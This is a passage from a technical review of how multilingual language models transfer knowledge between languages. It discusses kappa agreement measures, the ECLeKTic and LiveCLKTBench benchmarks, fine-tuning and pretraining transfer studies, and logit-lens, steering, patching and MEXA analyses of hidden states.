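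On ECLeKTic, the model did slightly better when it chose the language (53%) than when the researchers told it which language had the Wikipedia article (51%). The gap is only about twice its standard error, so it may be partly due to chance. It could also mean that the model doesn't always learn a fact best in the language of the article, or that thinking about a fact's origin helps in itself.

### Correcting for chance with kappa

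Kappa statistics deal with a different problem, the agreement that arises because a model favours certain answers. They subtract the agreement expected by chance and rescale the rest, so that 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. Versions of kappa differ in how they calculate the expected agreement.

Cohen's kappa compares two raters, which here are the same model in two languages. To estimate chance agreement, it multiplies each answer's share in one language by its share in the other and adds the products. Fleiss's kappa works for any number of raters. Its estimate pools the answers from all languages, squares each answer's share, and adds the squares.

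Suppose a model spreads its English answers evenly over A, B, C and D, but in Swahili it picks A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. Its English and Swahili answers match on 40% of questions. For Cohen's kappa, the expected agreement is 25%, so kappa is 0.20. For Fleiss's kappa, the pooled share of A is 47.5% and the other letters have 17.5% each, so the expected agreement is about 32% and kappa is 0.12. Fleiss's kappa is lower because it counts a preference that exists only in Swahili as disagreement.

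Both versions would detect the problem if a model like Gemma 3 1B does favour one label on MultiNLI. If a model gave the same label to 93% of the sentence pairs in each language and chose the exceptions at random, its labels in any two languages would match about 87% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

However, kappa does not separate agreement from accuracy. For the model at the start of this section, whose successes in English and Swahili are unrelated, kappa is 0.11 at 50% accuracy and 0.75 at 90% if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. Kappa rises because the model answers more questions correctly in both languages, and correct answers to the same question always match. Removing this effect requires an expected agreement based on accuracy, as in the κp score that *What if I ask in alia lingua?* uses.

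The difference matters for strong models. Suppose a model judges whether proposed answers are correct, and its verdicts in Swahili match its English ones 98% of the time. If it calls half of the answers correct in each language, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.96. But if its verdicts are also 96% accurate in both languages, they would agree about 92.3% of the time even if the errors in one language were unrelated to those in the other. Replacing 50% with 92.3% as the expected agreement lowers the result to 0.74. The model's errors still coincide far more often than unrelated errors would, but much less consistently than the 98% figure might suggest.

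Diskind and colleagues' grouping method couldn't add anything here because there are only two possible verdicts. Two wrong verdicts always match, so the agreement rate in each group is fixed at 0% or 100% and the surplus is always zero.

### Counting invalid answers

A model that writes its own answers sometimes gives one that matches none of the options. Leaving these answers out can make the model look more consistent than it is. *MuBench* probably has an example of the opposite problem, in which GPT-4o looks less consistent than it is. On the MMLU questions, GPT-4o's agreement averaged 85% among Slavic languages and 55% among Germanic ones, with very large differences between the Germanic pairs. Across all the tests, it scored 65% in German and 77% in Swedish, although there is far more German text online. *MuBench* required an exact match with an expected answer, so some of the German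 answers may have been right but in the wrong format.

*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* introduces Singleton Fleiss's kappa (κ_S), a version of Fleiss's kappa that treats each invalid answer as its own category. An invalid answer therefore never matches any other answer, including another invalid one.

Suppose a model answers 100 four-option questions in both English and Swahili. All its English answers are valid, but 40 of its Swahili answers aren't, and its answers match on 48 of the other 60 questions. If the valid answers are spread evenly over the four options, leaving out the 40 questions gives an agreement of 80% and a kappa of 0.73. Counting them gives an agreement of 48% and a κ_S of 0.38. The lower figure better describes what Swahili users would experience, but it doesn't show whether the model lacked the answer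 or just expressed it badly. Reporting the share of invalid answers in each language would help distinguish the two.

The study applied κ_S to multiple-choice questions about everyday life in eight languages, after removing references to particular countries. These questions have no single correct answer, so greater agreement can't come from greater accuracy. Before any extra training, κ_S was 0.31 for Qwen2.5 3B, 0.41 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.58 for Gemma 2 27B. Agreement was lower among the five languages with less text online than among English, Chinese and Spanish (0.27 versus 0.46 for Qwen).

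Kappa corrects for a model's preference for one answer letter, but not for its preference for certain content. If a model chose the typically American answer in every language, and that answer appeared under different letters, κ_S would be high even though the answers might be of little use to someone in Jakarta.

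## ECLeKTic and training experiments: whether knowledge moved between languages

A model could consist of two separate parts, one trained only on English text and the other only on Hindi text, with a switch that sends each question to the part for its language. On a test of 1,000 questions, the English part might get 800 right and the Hindi part 750, with 720 in common because schoolbooks and encyclopedias in the two languages cover much of the same material. Positive transfer from English to Hindi would then be 720/800, or 90%, which is 15 points above its baseline of 75%. Yet the English text would have contributed nothing to the Hindi answers, and deleting the English part would not change the Hindi score.

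Researchers have tried two ways to distinguish such a model from one that shares knowledge between languages. One is to ask only about facts that appear in a single language, and the other is to train a model further in one language and measure what changes in the others.

### Facts from a single Wikipedia

In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that people had written about in only one language. One of their questions is who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German films. The answer is Tobias Meister, who had an article on the German Wikipedia but on none of the other 11 in the study. A model that answers correctly in both German and Korean has probably used something it learned from German text to answer in Korean.

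The team sampled 100 articles from each of 12 Wikipedias, using versions from July 2023. Each article had at least 200 characters and 100 views that year, and no equivalent in the other 11 languages. Gemini wrote a question and answer from the first ten sentences of each article. Annotators then removed questions about general knowledge and added any context a foreign reader would need, such as specifying that "Survivor" in a Hebrew question meant the Israeli version of the show. Other annotators checked the machine translations.

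This left 384 questions, each in all 12 languages. Hindi is the source of 64 questions and German of only 16. English is the source of 39, so the benchmark mostly measures transfer from languages other than English.

Models write their own answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash judges them using the article's text. The benchmark's overall score is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly in both the source and the target language. Its transfer score is calculated like positive transfer from English, but with each question's source language in place of English. A model that can't transfer knowledge should get almost nothing right in the target language, apart from lucky guesses, so the transfer score's baseline is much lower than on an ordinary test.

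### Results by model

In a blog post that is also called *ECLeKTic*, Goldman and Shaham (2025) added a result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which came out after the paper. Dividing the overall score by the transfer score gives the share of questions each model got right in the source language:

| Model | Right in the source language | Transfer | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68% | 77.0% | 52.6% |
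| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 64% | 65.0% | 41.6% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 67.0% | 38.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56% | 62.3% | 34.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 60.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 40.3% | 8.7% |
| Mistral Nemo | 18% | 38.9% | 7.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12% | 23.5% | 2.8% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 9% | 17.2% | 1.6% |

The small open models did badly mostly because they didn't know the facts in any language. Olmo's transfer score is based on only about 36 questions.

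The improvement from Gemini 2.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro came mostly from better transfer between languages. Better knowledge in the source languages alone would have raised 2.0 Pro's overall score to about 44%, while better transfer alone would have raised it to about 49%.

Increasing a model's size seems to improve transfer less than knowledge. Goldman and colleagues tested seven Qwen 2.5 models and found that the transfer score levelled off at around 14 billion parameters. A further fivefold increase in size added only about 7 points to it, while the overall score kept rising. Larger models also answer harder questions, so a comparison limited to questions that all the larger models answered correctly in the source language would show whether transfer had stalled.

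### Reading and recall

To test whether wrong answers came from misreading the question, Goldman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the relevant passage in the source language along with the question in the target language. Its overall score rose from 34.5% to 94.3%. It could evidently understand the questions and express the answers, so most of its wrong answers were failures of recall. Giving it only the name of the source language and the title of the article raised the score to 47.4%.

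Small models may have more trouble with reading than large ones. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Where's Waldo?*, gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English that lacked a certain fact and one in another language that contained it. GPT-5.5 and the other large models found the fact about equally often whether the question was in English or in the other language. Three models with 8 billion parameters found it 12 to 18 points less often when the question was in English.

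A model that fails to recall a fact in one attempt may still be able to recall it in another. *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that a major cause of lower accuracy in the target language is that the model's answers vary more there. For example, a model might name Tobias Meister in 40% of its attempts in Korean and a different wrong actor in each of the others. A single attempt would usually fail, but the most common answer over many attempts would be right. Combining several attempts raised transfer scores by up to 12 points.

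### The role of script

Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score ranged from 23.5% (Portuguese to Japanese) to 100% (German to Indonesian). It was generally high among the seven languages that use the Latin alphabet. Indonesian is the most informative of these because it did about as well as the six European languages despite being unrelated to them. Transfer between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, was also better than transfer from Japanese to most other languages.

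The scores for single pairs are unreliable because they are based on so few questions. With 28 questions from Portuguese, a score of 23.5% probably means 4 successes out of 17. The pattern across whole groups of languages is more reliable.

Names may explain part of the effect of script. "Tobias Meister" is spelled the same in German and Indonesian, but in Japanese the model has to recognise and produce the name in a different script. It might therefore have access to the fact in Japanese but fail to connect it with the name in the question. If so, script should matter less for questions about dates and other facts that involve few names.

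Transfer also depended on direction, averaging 78.6% from Hindi to other languages and 59.6% from other languages to Hindi. Each source language has its own questions, though, so the two averages cover different facts. Indian newspapers publish a great deal in English, so a topic with an article only on the Hindi Wikipedia may be well covered in English elsewhere.

### Facts with more than one source

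ECLeKTic's main weakness is that Goldman and colleagues assume there is little text about a topic in a language if that language's Wikipedia has no article on it. Goldman and Shaham acknowledge that models may learn about the topics from other sources. An English article about a film could mention Meister, for instance, or a website could publish a machine translation of a German interview. Newer models may also have trained on Wikipedia articles written after July 2023, so part of Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement could come from newer text.

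The effect on the score is easy to estimate. Suppose a share λ of the facts also appears in the target language, and the model answers all of those correctly. Then

observed transfer = λ + (1 − λ) × true transfer

Gemini 2.0 Pro's score of 65% would mean a true transfer of 56% if λ were 20%, and of 42% if λ were 40%. True transfer would be zero only if 65% of the facts were available in the average target language, which seems unlikely because the annotators kept only questions of particular interest to speakers of one language.

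A second version of the benchmark has 964 questions based on heavily viewed articles that were missing from at least one of the 12 Wikipedias, and it tests models only in the languages without the article. People write more about popular topics outside Wikipedia, so if such text explained most of the successes, transfer should be much higher on this version. It was only slightly higher than on the first version for Gemini 2.0 Pro (67.8%) and GPT-4o (67.3%), and it fell to 56.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These questions also seem to be harder, so the comparison is imperfect, but it doesn't suggest that leakage is the main explanation.

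### New facts, learned in one language

Guo, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCLKTBench*, point out that ECLeKTic can't fully rule out leakage. They chose films, music videos and sports matches from January to August 2025, at least six months after the models' training data ended, and dropped any that a model could already describe. They then trained each model further on documents about the rest in one of five languages and asked it four-option questions in all five. One question was about the final score of a baseball game played that August.

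Four of their models also appear in the ECLeKTic results:

| Model | Transfer on ECLeKTic | Transfer on LiveCLKTBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 40.3% | 73.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 38.9% | 64.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.5% | 74.7% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 17.2% | 56.7% |

The higher scores don't show that new facts transfer better than old ones, because the languages differ and a model can get a four-option question right by guessing.

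Guessing can also make transfer look worse than it is. Olmo's scores imply that it got about 39% of the questions right in the language it had just trained on. If it guessed at random whenever it hadn't learned the answer, it learned about 19% of the answers and guessed another 20% correctly. A lucky guess has a one in four chance of being right again in another language. Under this assumption, about 90% of the facts Olmo had learned would have carried over, although its transfer score was only 57%.

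Some questions may be easy to guess in any language, which has the opposite effect. One asks about the main theme of a pop song's lyrics, and a model could often answer that without knowing the song. Guo and colleagues write that a correct answer in the target language must come from transfer, but this holds only for questions that a model can't guess. Their published scores include what the models would have scored without the extra training, which would be the natural baseline to subtract.

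Transfer into Japanese and Mandarin was the weakest. Transfer from English to Japanese often scored lower than from Japanese to English, perhaps because the models are better at answering in English, whichever language they learned the fact in.

### Fine-tuning on one language at a time

Training in one language can also transfer a skill to other languages. In *Donors and Recipients*, Dymkiewicz, Vulić and colleagues (2025) studied this with seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They used eight benchmarks, which test science questions, general knowledge, commonsense sentence completion (HellaSwag), pronouns, truthfulness, mathematics, programming and social stereotypes. Each benchmark covers between four and just over 30 languages, and together they cover 39.

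The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of a model on one benchmark in one language, then tested it on the other combinations of benchmark and language. These were the changes from the original model's scores:

| What differed from the training data | Mean change in points | Scores that rose | Scores that fell by more than 1 point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the language | +1.6 | 67% | 11% |
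| Only the task | −1.6 | 39% | 31% |
| Both | −1.2 | 35% | 28% |

Training a model on a task in one language usually helped slightly with the same task in other languages. It often made the model somewhat worse at other tasks, even in the language of the training data.

The gains in other languages depended heavily on the task. They averaged 10.5 points for stereotypes and 4.2 for truthfulness, but only 0.75 for general knowledge, and mathematics scores fell by 3.2 points. This suggests that the models mostly learned to handle a type of question. A model can learn from Spanish examples to avoid stereotyped answers, and then avoid them in Dutch, without transferring any fact between the two languages.

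### Is English the best source?

Dymkiewicz and colleagues give each language a donor score, the average change in other languages after training on the same task in that language. English scores +1.3 points, which puts it 28th of 39. But the languages appear in different benchmarks, so the ranking is misleading:

| Training language | Donor score | Benchmarks that include it |
| --- | --- | --- |
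| Turkish | +7.1 | 1 (stereotypes) |
| Dutch | +4.9 | 4 |
| Vietnamese | +4.0 | 4 |
| English | +1.3 | 8 |
| Yoruba | −5.4 | 1 (general knowledge) |

Turkish seems to have been a below-average source on the stereotype benchmark, the only one in which it appears, where the average gain was 10.5 points. The researchers nevertheless describe it as the clearest hub for transfer. English's average, by contrast, includes the poor results for mathematics and programming. Yoruba's low score is more meaningful because the average gain for general knowledge was slightly positive.

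A fairer comparison is between English as a source and English as a target, because both cover the same eight benchmarks. In this study, training in other languages raised English scores by an average of 3.3 points, while training in English raised scores in other languages by 1.3. A model may learn a task from examples in any language but perform it best in English, where its other abilities are strongest.

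### Arabic and its relatives

If fine-tuning passed on knowledge of the training language, related languages should gain the most. To test this, Haj Ahmed, Zhang and Grissom (2026), in *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer*, fine-tuned seven models on 4,800 Belebele items in six Arabic dialects. They then gave the models 100 questions in each of three related languages (Hebrew, Amharic and Maltese) and three unrelated ones (Japanese, Korean and French). None of these questions appeared in the training data in any language.

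The two gpt-oss models improved greatly and the other five hardly at all. For the five models that can reason in writing, the researchers also measured how much reasoning helped the original model, without any training. These are the average accuracies over the six languages:

| Model | Original | After training on Arabic | Original, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-120b | 45.3% | 78.8% | 86.3% |
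| gpt-oss-20b | 58.5% | 80.5% | 81.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% | 75.2% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% | 84.0% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.2% | 90.5% | 87.5% |

After training, gpt-oss-120b gained 44 points in Hebrew, but also 33 in French and 32 in Korean. Letting the model reason, without training, brought gains at least as large, so it could already read these languages. The researchers scored the model on picking an answer number straight away, which it had apparently struggled to do. They conclude that the training mainly taught the models the format of the task. The instructions were in Arabic even when the passage was in French, so practice with those instructions may also have helped.

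Among results with the same original accuracy, the related languages gained 8.2 points less than the unrelated ones. Amharic is one of only three related languages, and models handle it poorly. Even with reasoning, gpt-oss-120b reached only 61% in Amharic, compared with 96% in French, so training had less room to help. The gap therefore doesn't show that being related to Arabic hurts.

The Arabic and Hebrew scripts both write mostly consonants, but Hebrew gained no clear advantage from this similarity. This doesn't contradict the ECLeKTic results, because the two alphabets have different letters, so Arabic and Hebrew don't share words and names that look the same, as German and Indonesian do.

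The study didn't train any model on French or English for comparison. If French training had raised the Hebrew scores just as much, there would be stronger evidence that the format has a general effect.

### English in pretraining

Fine-tuning changes a model already trained on text in many languages, so to see what English contributes from the start, researchers have to train models with and without it. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) did this in *ATLAS* as part of a study of 774 training runs.

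They trained one model on a target language alone and another on an even mix of the target and a source language. They then counted how much text the bilingual model needed to predict unseen text in the target language as well as the other model did after 42 billion tokens. The bilingual transfer score is

score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needed) / (42 billion)

A bilingual model that needs 84 billion tokens scores 0. Half of those tokens are in the target language, so it needs as much target-language text as the other model, and the source language made no difference. If it needs only 63 billion, it scores 0.5, because the source language replaced some of the target-language text. If it needs 105 billion, it scores −0.5, because the source language hindered learning.

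English was among the five best sources by this measure for 19 of 30 target languages, ahead of French (16), Spanish (13) and Hebrew (11). But most of the scores are estimates, because the researchers measured only 80 language pairs directly. Hebrew wasn't among the ten languages in the bilingual training runs, so its surprisingly high rank is based entirely on estimates.

Adding a second language usually slowed learning, with an average score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. In some cases, English may rank among the best sources only because it interfered less than the alternatives. Part of the slowdown comes from the limited capacity of the models, which had 2 billion parameters in these comparisons.

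Training a model on one language does seem to help it with others if it has enough capacity. Longpre and colleagues estimate that a model can cover four times as many languages without getting worse in any of them if it has 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language.

The benefit often went in only one direction. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A. English also seemed to gain less from other languages than they gained from English, the opposite of the fine-tuning result. Both findings can be true because a model can learn a lot from English text in pretraining, while fine-tuning may mostly teach it a format.

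### What the two-part model would score

We can now run the model from the start of this section through each of these tests. The last column is for a variant whose two parts still store their facts separately but share a component that chooses among answer options:

| Measure | Two separate parts | Separate facts, shared answer selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive transfer from English to Hindi | 90% | 90% |
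| ECLeKTic transfer, no leakage | about 0% | about 0% |
| ECLeKTic transfer, 30% of facts in both languages | about 30% | about 30% |
| LiveCLKTBench transfer, random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Change in Hindi after fine-tuning on a task in English | 0 | may be positive |
| ATLAS score from English to Hindi | 0 | about 0 |

The ATLAS score is based on the assumption that the Hindi part is as large as the Hindi-only model it is compared with. Positive transfer is the only measure that makes the two-part model look as if English had helped it a lot. Fine-tuning can't distinguish the variant from a model that shares facts between languages, because better answer selection alone would raise the Hindi score.

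None of these tests measures how much of a particular model's positive transfer on a benchmark like mMMLU is due to English text. Measuring this would require training a second copy of the model without English text and comparing the two models' Hindi answers question by question. If the copy still got 690 of the 720 shared questions right, English text would account for at most about 30 of them, or 4%. Longpre and colleagues trained models on Hindi alone and on Hindi with English, but their study compares how well the models predict text, not which questions they answer correctly.

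## Hidden states and English: the logit lens, steering and alignment scores

Examining a finished model's hidden states while it answers is a cheaper way to look for shared knowledge than training a second copy of the model without English. Lim and colleagues did this with the six Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models whose consistency and transfer they had measured. They argue that a model can process a question either in a space that all languages share, which lies close to English, or in a space specific to the question's language. They think answers are less accurate and less consistent when the model uses the language-specific space.

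### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a language model compares its final hidden state h with an output vector u for every token in its vocabulary. The score of token t, called its logit, is

logit(t) = u_t · h,

and the token's probability is proportional to e^logit. The logit lens applies this step to the hidden state of an earlier layer, which gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there.

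Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, applied the logit lens to Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English text. Their prompts were in languages other than English and had only one correct next token. In one task, the model had to translate a word between two of these languages, such as German *Buch* into French *livre*. The middle layers often gave the English word, here "book", a higher probability than the French one. The French word overtook it only in the last layers.

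Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers represent the concept in an abstract form that is closer to English than to other languages, rather than translating through English as they appear to.

An invented example with hidden states of only two numbers shows how this could happen. The first number stands for the concept of a book and the second for a pull towards French. The output vectors are (1, 0.2) for "book" and (0.8, 0.9) for "livre":

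| Hidden state | Logit of "book" | Logit of "livre" | More probable word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4, 0) | 4.0 | 3.2 | "book", by a factor of 2.2 |
| (4, 2) | 4.4 | 5.0 | "livre", by a factor of 1.8 |

The first state contains no information about language, but the lens shows an English word because the output vector for "book" is closer to the concept. In the second state, the concept is the same, but the lens shows a French word. The lens measures how close a state is to output tokens, and the language of the closest token may differ from the language of the computation, if the computation has one.

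### Larger models lean towards the question's language

Lim and colleagues used the lens to compare the answer options in the question's own language with their English equivalents:

log ratio = log [p(options in the question's language) / p(options in English)]

If a layer gives the Swahili options 2% of the probability and the English ones 8%, the log ratio is log 0.25, or about −1.4. A negative value means the hidden state is closer to English, and a positive value means it is closer to Swahili.

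In the smaller models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Qwen 2.5 3B), the early layers were closer to the question's language, the middle layers to English and the last layers to the question's language again. In Gemma 2 27B, the layers were closer to the question's language than to English from layer 22 onwards, just under halfway through the model. The two larger Qwen models were also closer to the question's language than the smallest one was.

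The researchers also plotted the hidden states for 50 Belebele questions in several languages, after reducing the states to the few directions in which they varied most. In Gemma 2 9B, most languages overlapped between layers 18 and 38. Yoruba was the last to move towards the others and never fully joined them. In Gemma 2 27B, the languages overlapped only partly, between layers 14 and 26, and then separated into tight clusters.

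Lim and colleagues argue from these results that larger models process each language more separately, although studies of other models give conflicting evidence on the effect of size. The two-number example suggests a simpler possibility, that a larger model might represent the same shared concepts but add the pull towards the output language in an earlier layer. The log ratio would then turn positive sooner, and the plots would show separate clusters because language would account for most of the variation. The model could still retrieve facts from one shared place.

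The prompts may also affect the ratio. They list the options in the question's language and ask for a letter, so the model can answer without outputting the text of an option. A Swahili prompt therefore contains the Swahili options but not the English ones. If larger models retain more of the prompt's wording for copying, the Swahili options would become more probable for that reason alone. Listing the options in a third language would help test this.

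### Correlations across languages

To connect the log ratio to the model's answers, Lim and colleagues calculated each language's average ratio and correlated it with that language's scores. These are the results for the Qwen models, with positive transfer averaged over all source languages:

| Score | Benchmark | 3B | 7B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Belebele | −0.4 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
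| Consistency | mMMLU | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Consistency | mHellaSwag | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Positive transfer | Belebele | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| Positive transfer | mMMLU | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Positive transfer | mHellaSwag | −0.9 | −1.0 | −0.9 |

Most of the correlations are negative, as the researchers expected, meaning that languages further from English inside the model tend to score lower. For Gemma 2 2B, the correlation for consistency is −0.9 on mMMLU and −1.0 on mHellaSwag. For Gemma 2 9B, however, the correlation on mHellaSwag is zero.

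The strongest correlations come from the benchmark with the fewest languages, mHellaSwag, which has only nine besides English. With nine data points, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.9 runs from about −0.59 to −0.98. On Belebele, which has 121 other language variants, the correlation is weak for the 7B model and absent for the 32B one. Lim and colleagues suggest that working away from English hurts larger models less.

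The amount of training text could also produce these correlations. A language with little text usually has low accuracy and low consistency, and the model may also fail to map its words to the shared space. If the amount of text correlated at −0.77 with the log ratio and 0.77 with consistency, the ratio and consistency would correlate at about −0.6 even if neither affected the other.

The high log ratio may also be a result of poor comprehension rather than a cause of worse answers. A model that doesn't understand a Yoruba question has no concept to represent, so its hidden states may stay close to the Yoruba words it has just read.

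### Steering towards English

Changing the hidden states directly is a better test of cause and effect. For each language, Lim and colleagues took 50 parallel questions and calculated the average difference between the English hidden states and those in the other language at the last token of the prompt. For Swahili, the steering vector is

v = average of (h_English − h_Swahili),

and the steered model continues from

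h′ = h_Swahili + γ · v,

where the multiplier γ sets the strength of the push. They then tested the steered models on questions they had not used to make the vector.

Steering made Gemma 2 2B more accurate and more consistent with English, and it increased positive transfer from English. Accuracy peaked at a γ between 2 and 3. Steering worked best in the middle layers, where the languages overlap most. On Belebele, low-resource languages written in the Latin alphabet gained the most. Gains on mMMLU were smaller, perhaps because the same vector is used for questions from 57 subjects.

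The same vector goes into every Swahili question, so it can't contain the answer to any particular one. When the model newly answers a question correctly, other than by luck, it must be using information it already had. This is the study's best evidence that small models contain more information than their Swahili answers reflect.

It is much less clear whether steering restores the model's normal way of sharing knowledge between languages. A γ of 1 would move the average Swahili state exactly onto the average English one, but the best results came from moving it two or three times that far. Steering in this direction evidently affects the answers, but that doesn't show that the model uses the direction without steering.

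The vector may also contain differences other than language. At the last token, the model is about to output a letter. If it tends to choose D when unsure in Swahili and A when unsure in English, the vector will include that difference, and adding it will shift uncertain Swahili answers towards A. Agreement with English would rise without any sharing of knowledge. Accuracy could rise too, if the preference for D had been overriding weak evidence for the right answer.

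The rise in positive transfer adds little to the rise in accuracy, because higher accuracy in the target language also raises the baseline.

A useful control would be to steer the hidden states for Swahili inputs towards French. If that helped as much as steering towards English, the benefit would come from leaving the Swahili region rather than from moving towards English in particular. *When Less Language is More* reports that removing the language-specific part of the hidden states improved reasoning in 10 open models and 11 languages, as long as the top layers kept the information they needed to produce the right language. This supports the idea that language-specific processing interferes with reasoning, but it doesn't show that English is the best language to steer towards.

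Steering helped larger models less. Lim and colleagues offer two possible reasons: these models have less room to improve, and their hidden states may differ between languages in ways that adding a single vector can't correct. Limited room to improve can't be the whole explanation, because even the larger models remained poor at Yoruba. If steering did make the largest Qwen model less accurate on mMMLU and mHellaSwag, that model may have had useful knowledge that it could access only in the question's own language.

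The researchers acknowledge that they tested steering only on multiple-choice questions and that each language needs its own vector, so the method may not work elsewhere. They chose the logit lens for its simplicity over more expressive methods that require training. They also warn against pushing models towards English on tasks other than reasoning, since this could reinforce cultural and linguistic biases.

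### Comparing questions within one language

The amount of training text can't explain differences between questions in the same language. *Can you map it to English?* (Ravisankar, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the questions a model answered correctly in both English and another language with those it answered correctly only in English. For Llama 3.1 8B on the Italian version of Belebele, these groups have 575 and 148 questions, so positive transfer from English is 80%, against a baseline of 69%.

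One of their alignment scores uses the hidden states for the passage combined with each answer option. In the insect example, the English text ending in "hiding spaces" must be more similar to the Swahili text with the same ending than to the Swahili text ending in "food supply". The question counts as aligned if this holds for all the options.

Three such scores, applied across several languages and benchmarks, gave 33 comparisons. Alignment was higher for the questions with successful transfer in 30 of them, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Chance alone would produce one or two significant results, so the link is probably real but seems weak. The comparisons overlap because the three scores cover the same questions.

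Some of the failures may reflect lucky guesses in English rather than failed transfer. Llama's English accuracy on Belebele was 80.3%. If it guessed at random whenever it didn't know the answer, about 59 of its 723 correct English answers were lucky, and it would get about 44 of those wrong in Italian, which could account for 30% of the 148 failures.

The researchers then used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. They ran each of the 148 questions in English and Italian and replaced the Italian hidden state at one token and one layer with the English one. Patching the second-to-last token at layer 14 of 32 corrected 102 of the 148 answers (68.9%).

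The English state might have carried only the correct letter, so a repeat of the test used the state from an unrelated English question with the same correct letter. For 61 of the 148 questions (41.2%), only the state from the matching question corrected the answer. For the other 41 corrected answers, the letter alone may have been enough.

This control improves on steering with no comparison, but it doesn't rule out that the patch gives the Italian run the answer instead of fixing its understanding of the question. By layer 14, the English state may already represent the answer, such as "hiding spaces", which a state from an unrelated question wouldn't supply. The result does show that the model's later layers can use a state computed in English to answer a prompt in Italian, so the two languages must share some of the processing after that point.

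Patching from French on questions the model answers correctly in French would show whether English has a special role. *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* also uses patching to examine whether Llama 2 represents concepts independently of language, as Wendler and colleagues proposed.

Failures can also occur after the shared stage. Ravisankar and colleagues mention several studies in which the logit lens shows the correct English word in the middle layers but the model fails to produce it in the target language. A multiple-choice test that requires only a letter can't detect this, because the letters are the same in every language. Multiple-choice scores may therefore overstate how consistent a model's free-form answers would be.

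### Predicting accuracy from alignment with English

If models rely on a shared space near English, their accuracy in a language should depend on how well they map the language to that space. Kargaran and colleagues developed MEXA, a score that estimates this without test questions.

It needs about 100 English sentences and their translations. The model's hidden states turn each sentence into a single vector, a weighted average over its tokens in which later tokens count for more because they contain information from the earlier ones. If c_ij is the similarity between sentence i in Swahili and sentence j in English, then

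MEXA = share of sentences i for which c_ii is greater than every c_ij and c_ji with j ≠ i.

In other words, a pair counts only if each sentence is more similar to its own translation than to any other sentence in that language. With three sentences, the similarities might be:

| | English 1 | English 2 | English 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swahili 1 | **0.80** | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Swahili 2 | 0.78 | **0.76** | 0.72 |
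| Swahili 3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | **0.81** |

Pairs 1 and 3 count, but pair 2 doesn't, because the second Swahili sentence is more similar to the first English one (0.78) than to its own translation (0.76). The score is 2/3. If the similarities were random, each of n pairs would have a 1 in 2n − 1 chance of counting, or 0.5% with 100 pairs.

The average similarity of translations is easier to calculate than MEXA but less informative, because unrelated sentences often have similar vectors too. For Gemma 1 7B, the correlation with Belebele accuracy across languages was 0.77 for average similarity and 0.93 for MEXA.

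MEXA gives a model one score per layer, and Kargaran and colleagues combine these scores by taking either the mean or the maximum. Over nine models and 116 languages, the average correlation with Belebele accuracy was 0.90 with the mean and 0.91 with the maximum. These scores used sentences from Flores-200, which also supplied Belebele's passages, and this overlap may slightly inflate the correlations. With Bible verses, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.88. The researchers attribute the difference to the Bible's older language and less exact translations.

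To predict a model's accuracy, they multiply its MEXA score by its English accuracy and place the result on a line that starts at the 25% guessing rate. Their ideal line can go too high, however. Llama 2 7B scored 48% on Belebele in English, but the line would give it 61% in a perfectly aligned language. A formula that ends at the English accuracy avoids this:

predicted accuracy = 25% + MEXA × (English accuracy − 25%)

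Here are the results of this formula with the maximum scores from Flores-200, averaged over the languages other than English:

| Model | MEXA | English accuracy | Predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 | 95% | 79% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 92% | 73% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.65 | 88% | 66% | 57% |
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 0.47 | 84% | 53% | 45% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.25 | 48% | 31% | 30% |
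| OLMo 1.7 7B | 0.20 | 77% | 35% | 36% |

The predictions are close for four of the models and 8 or 9 points too high for the other two. Llama 2 is better aligned than OLMo but less accurate in languages other than English, because it is weaker in English and so less ability transfers to them.

MEXA is clearly useful for forecasting accuracy in languages without benchmarks, but it has the same weakness as the log ratio when used as evidence that alignment causes accuracy. If alignment and accuracy each had a correlation of 0.95 with the amount of training text, they would have a correlation of 0.90 with each other even if nothing else connected them.

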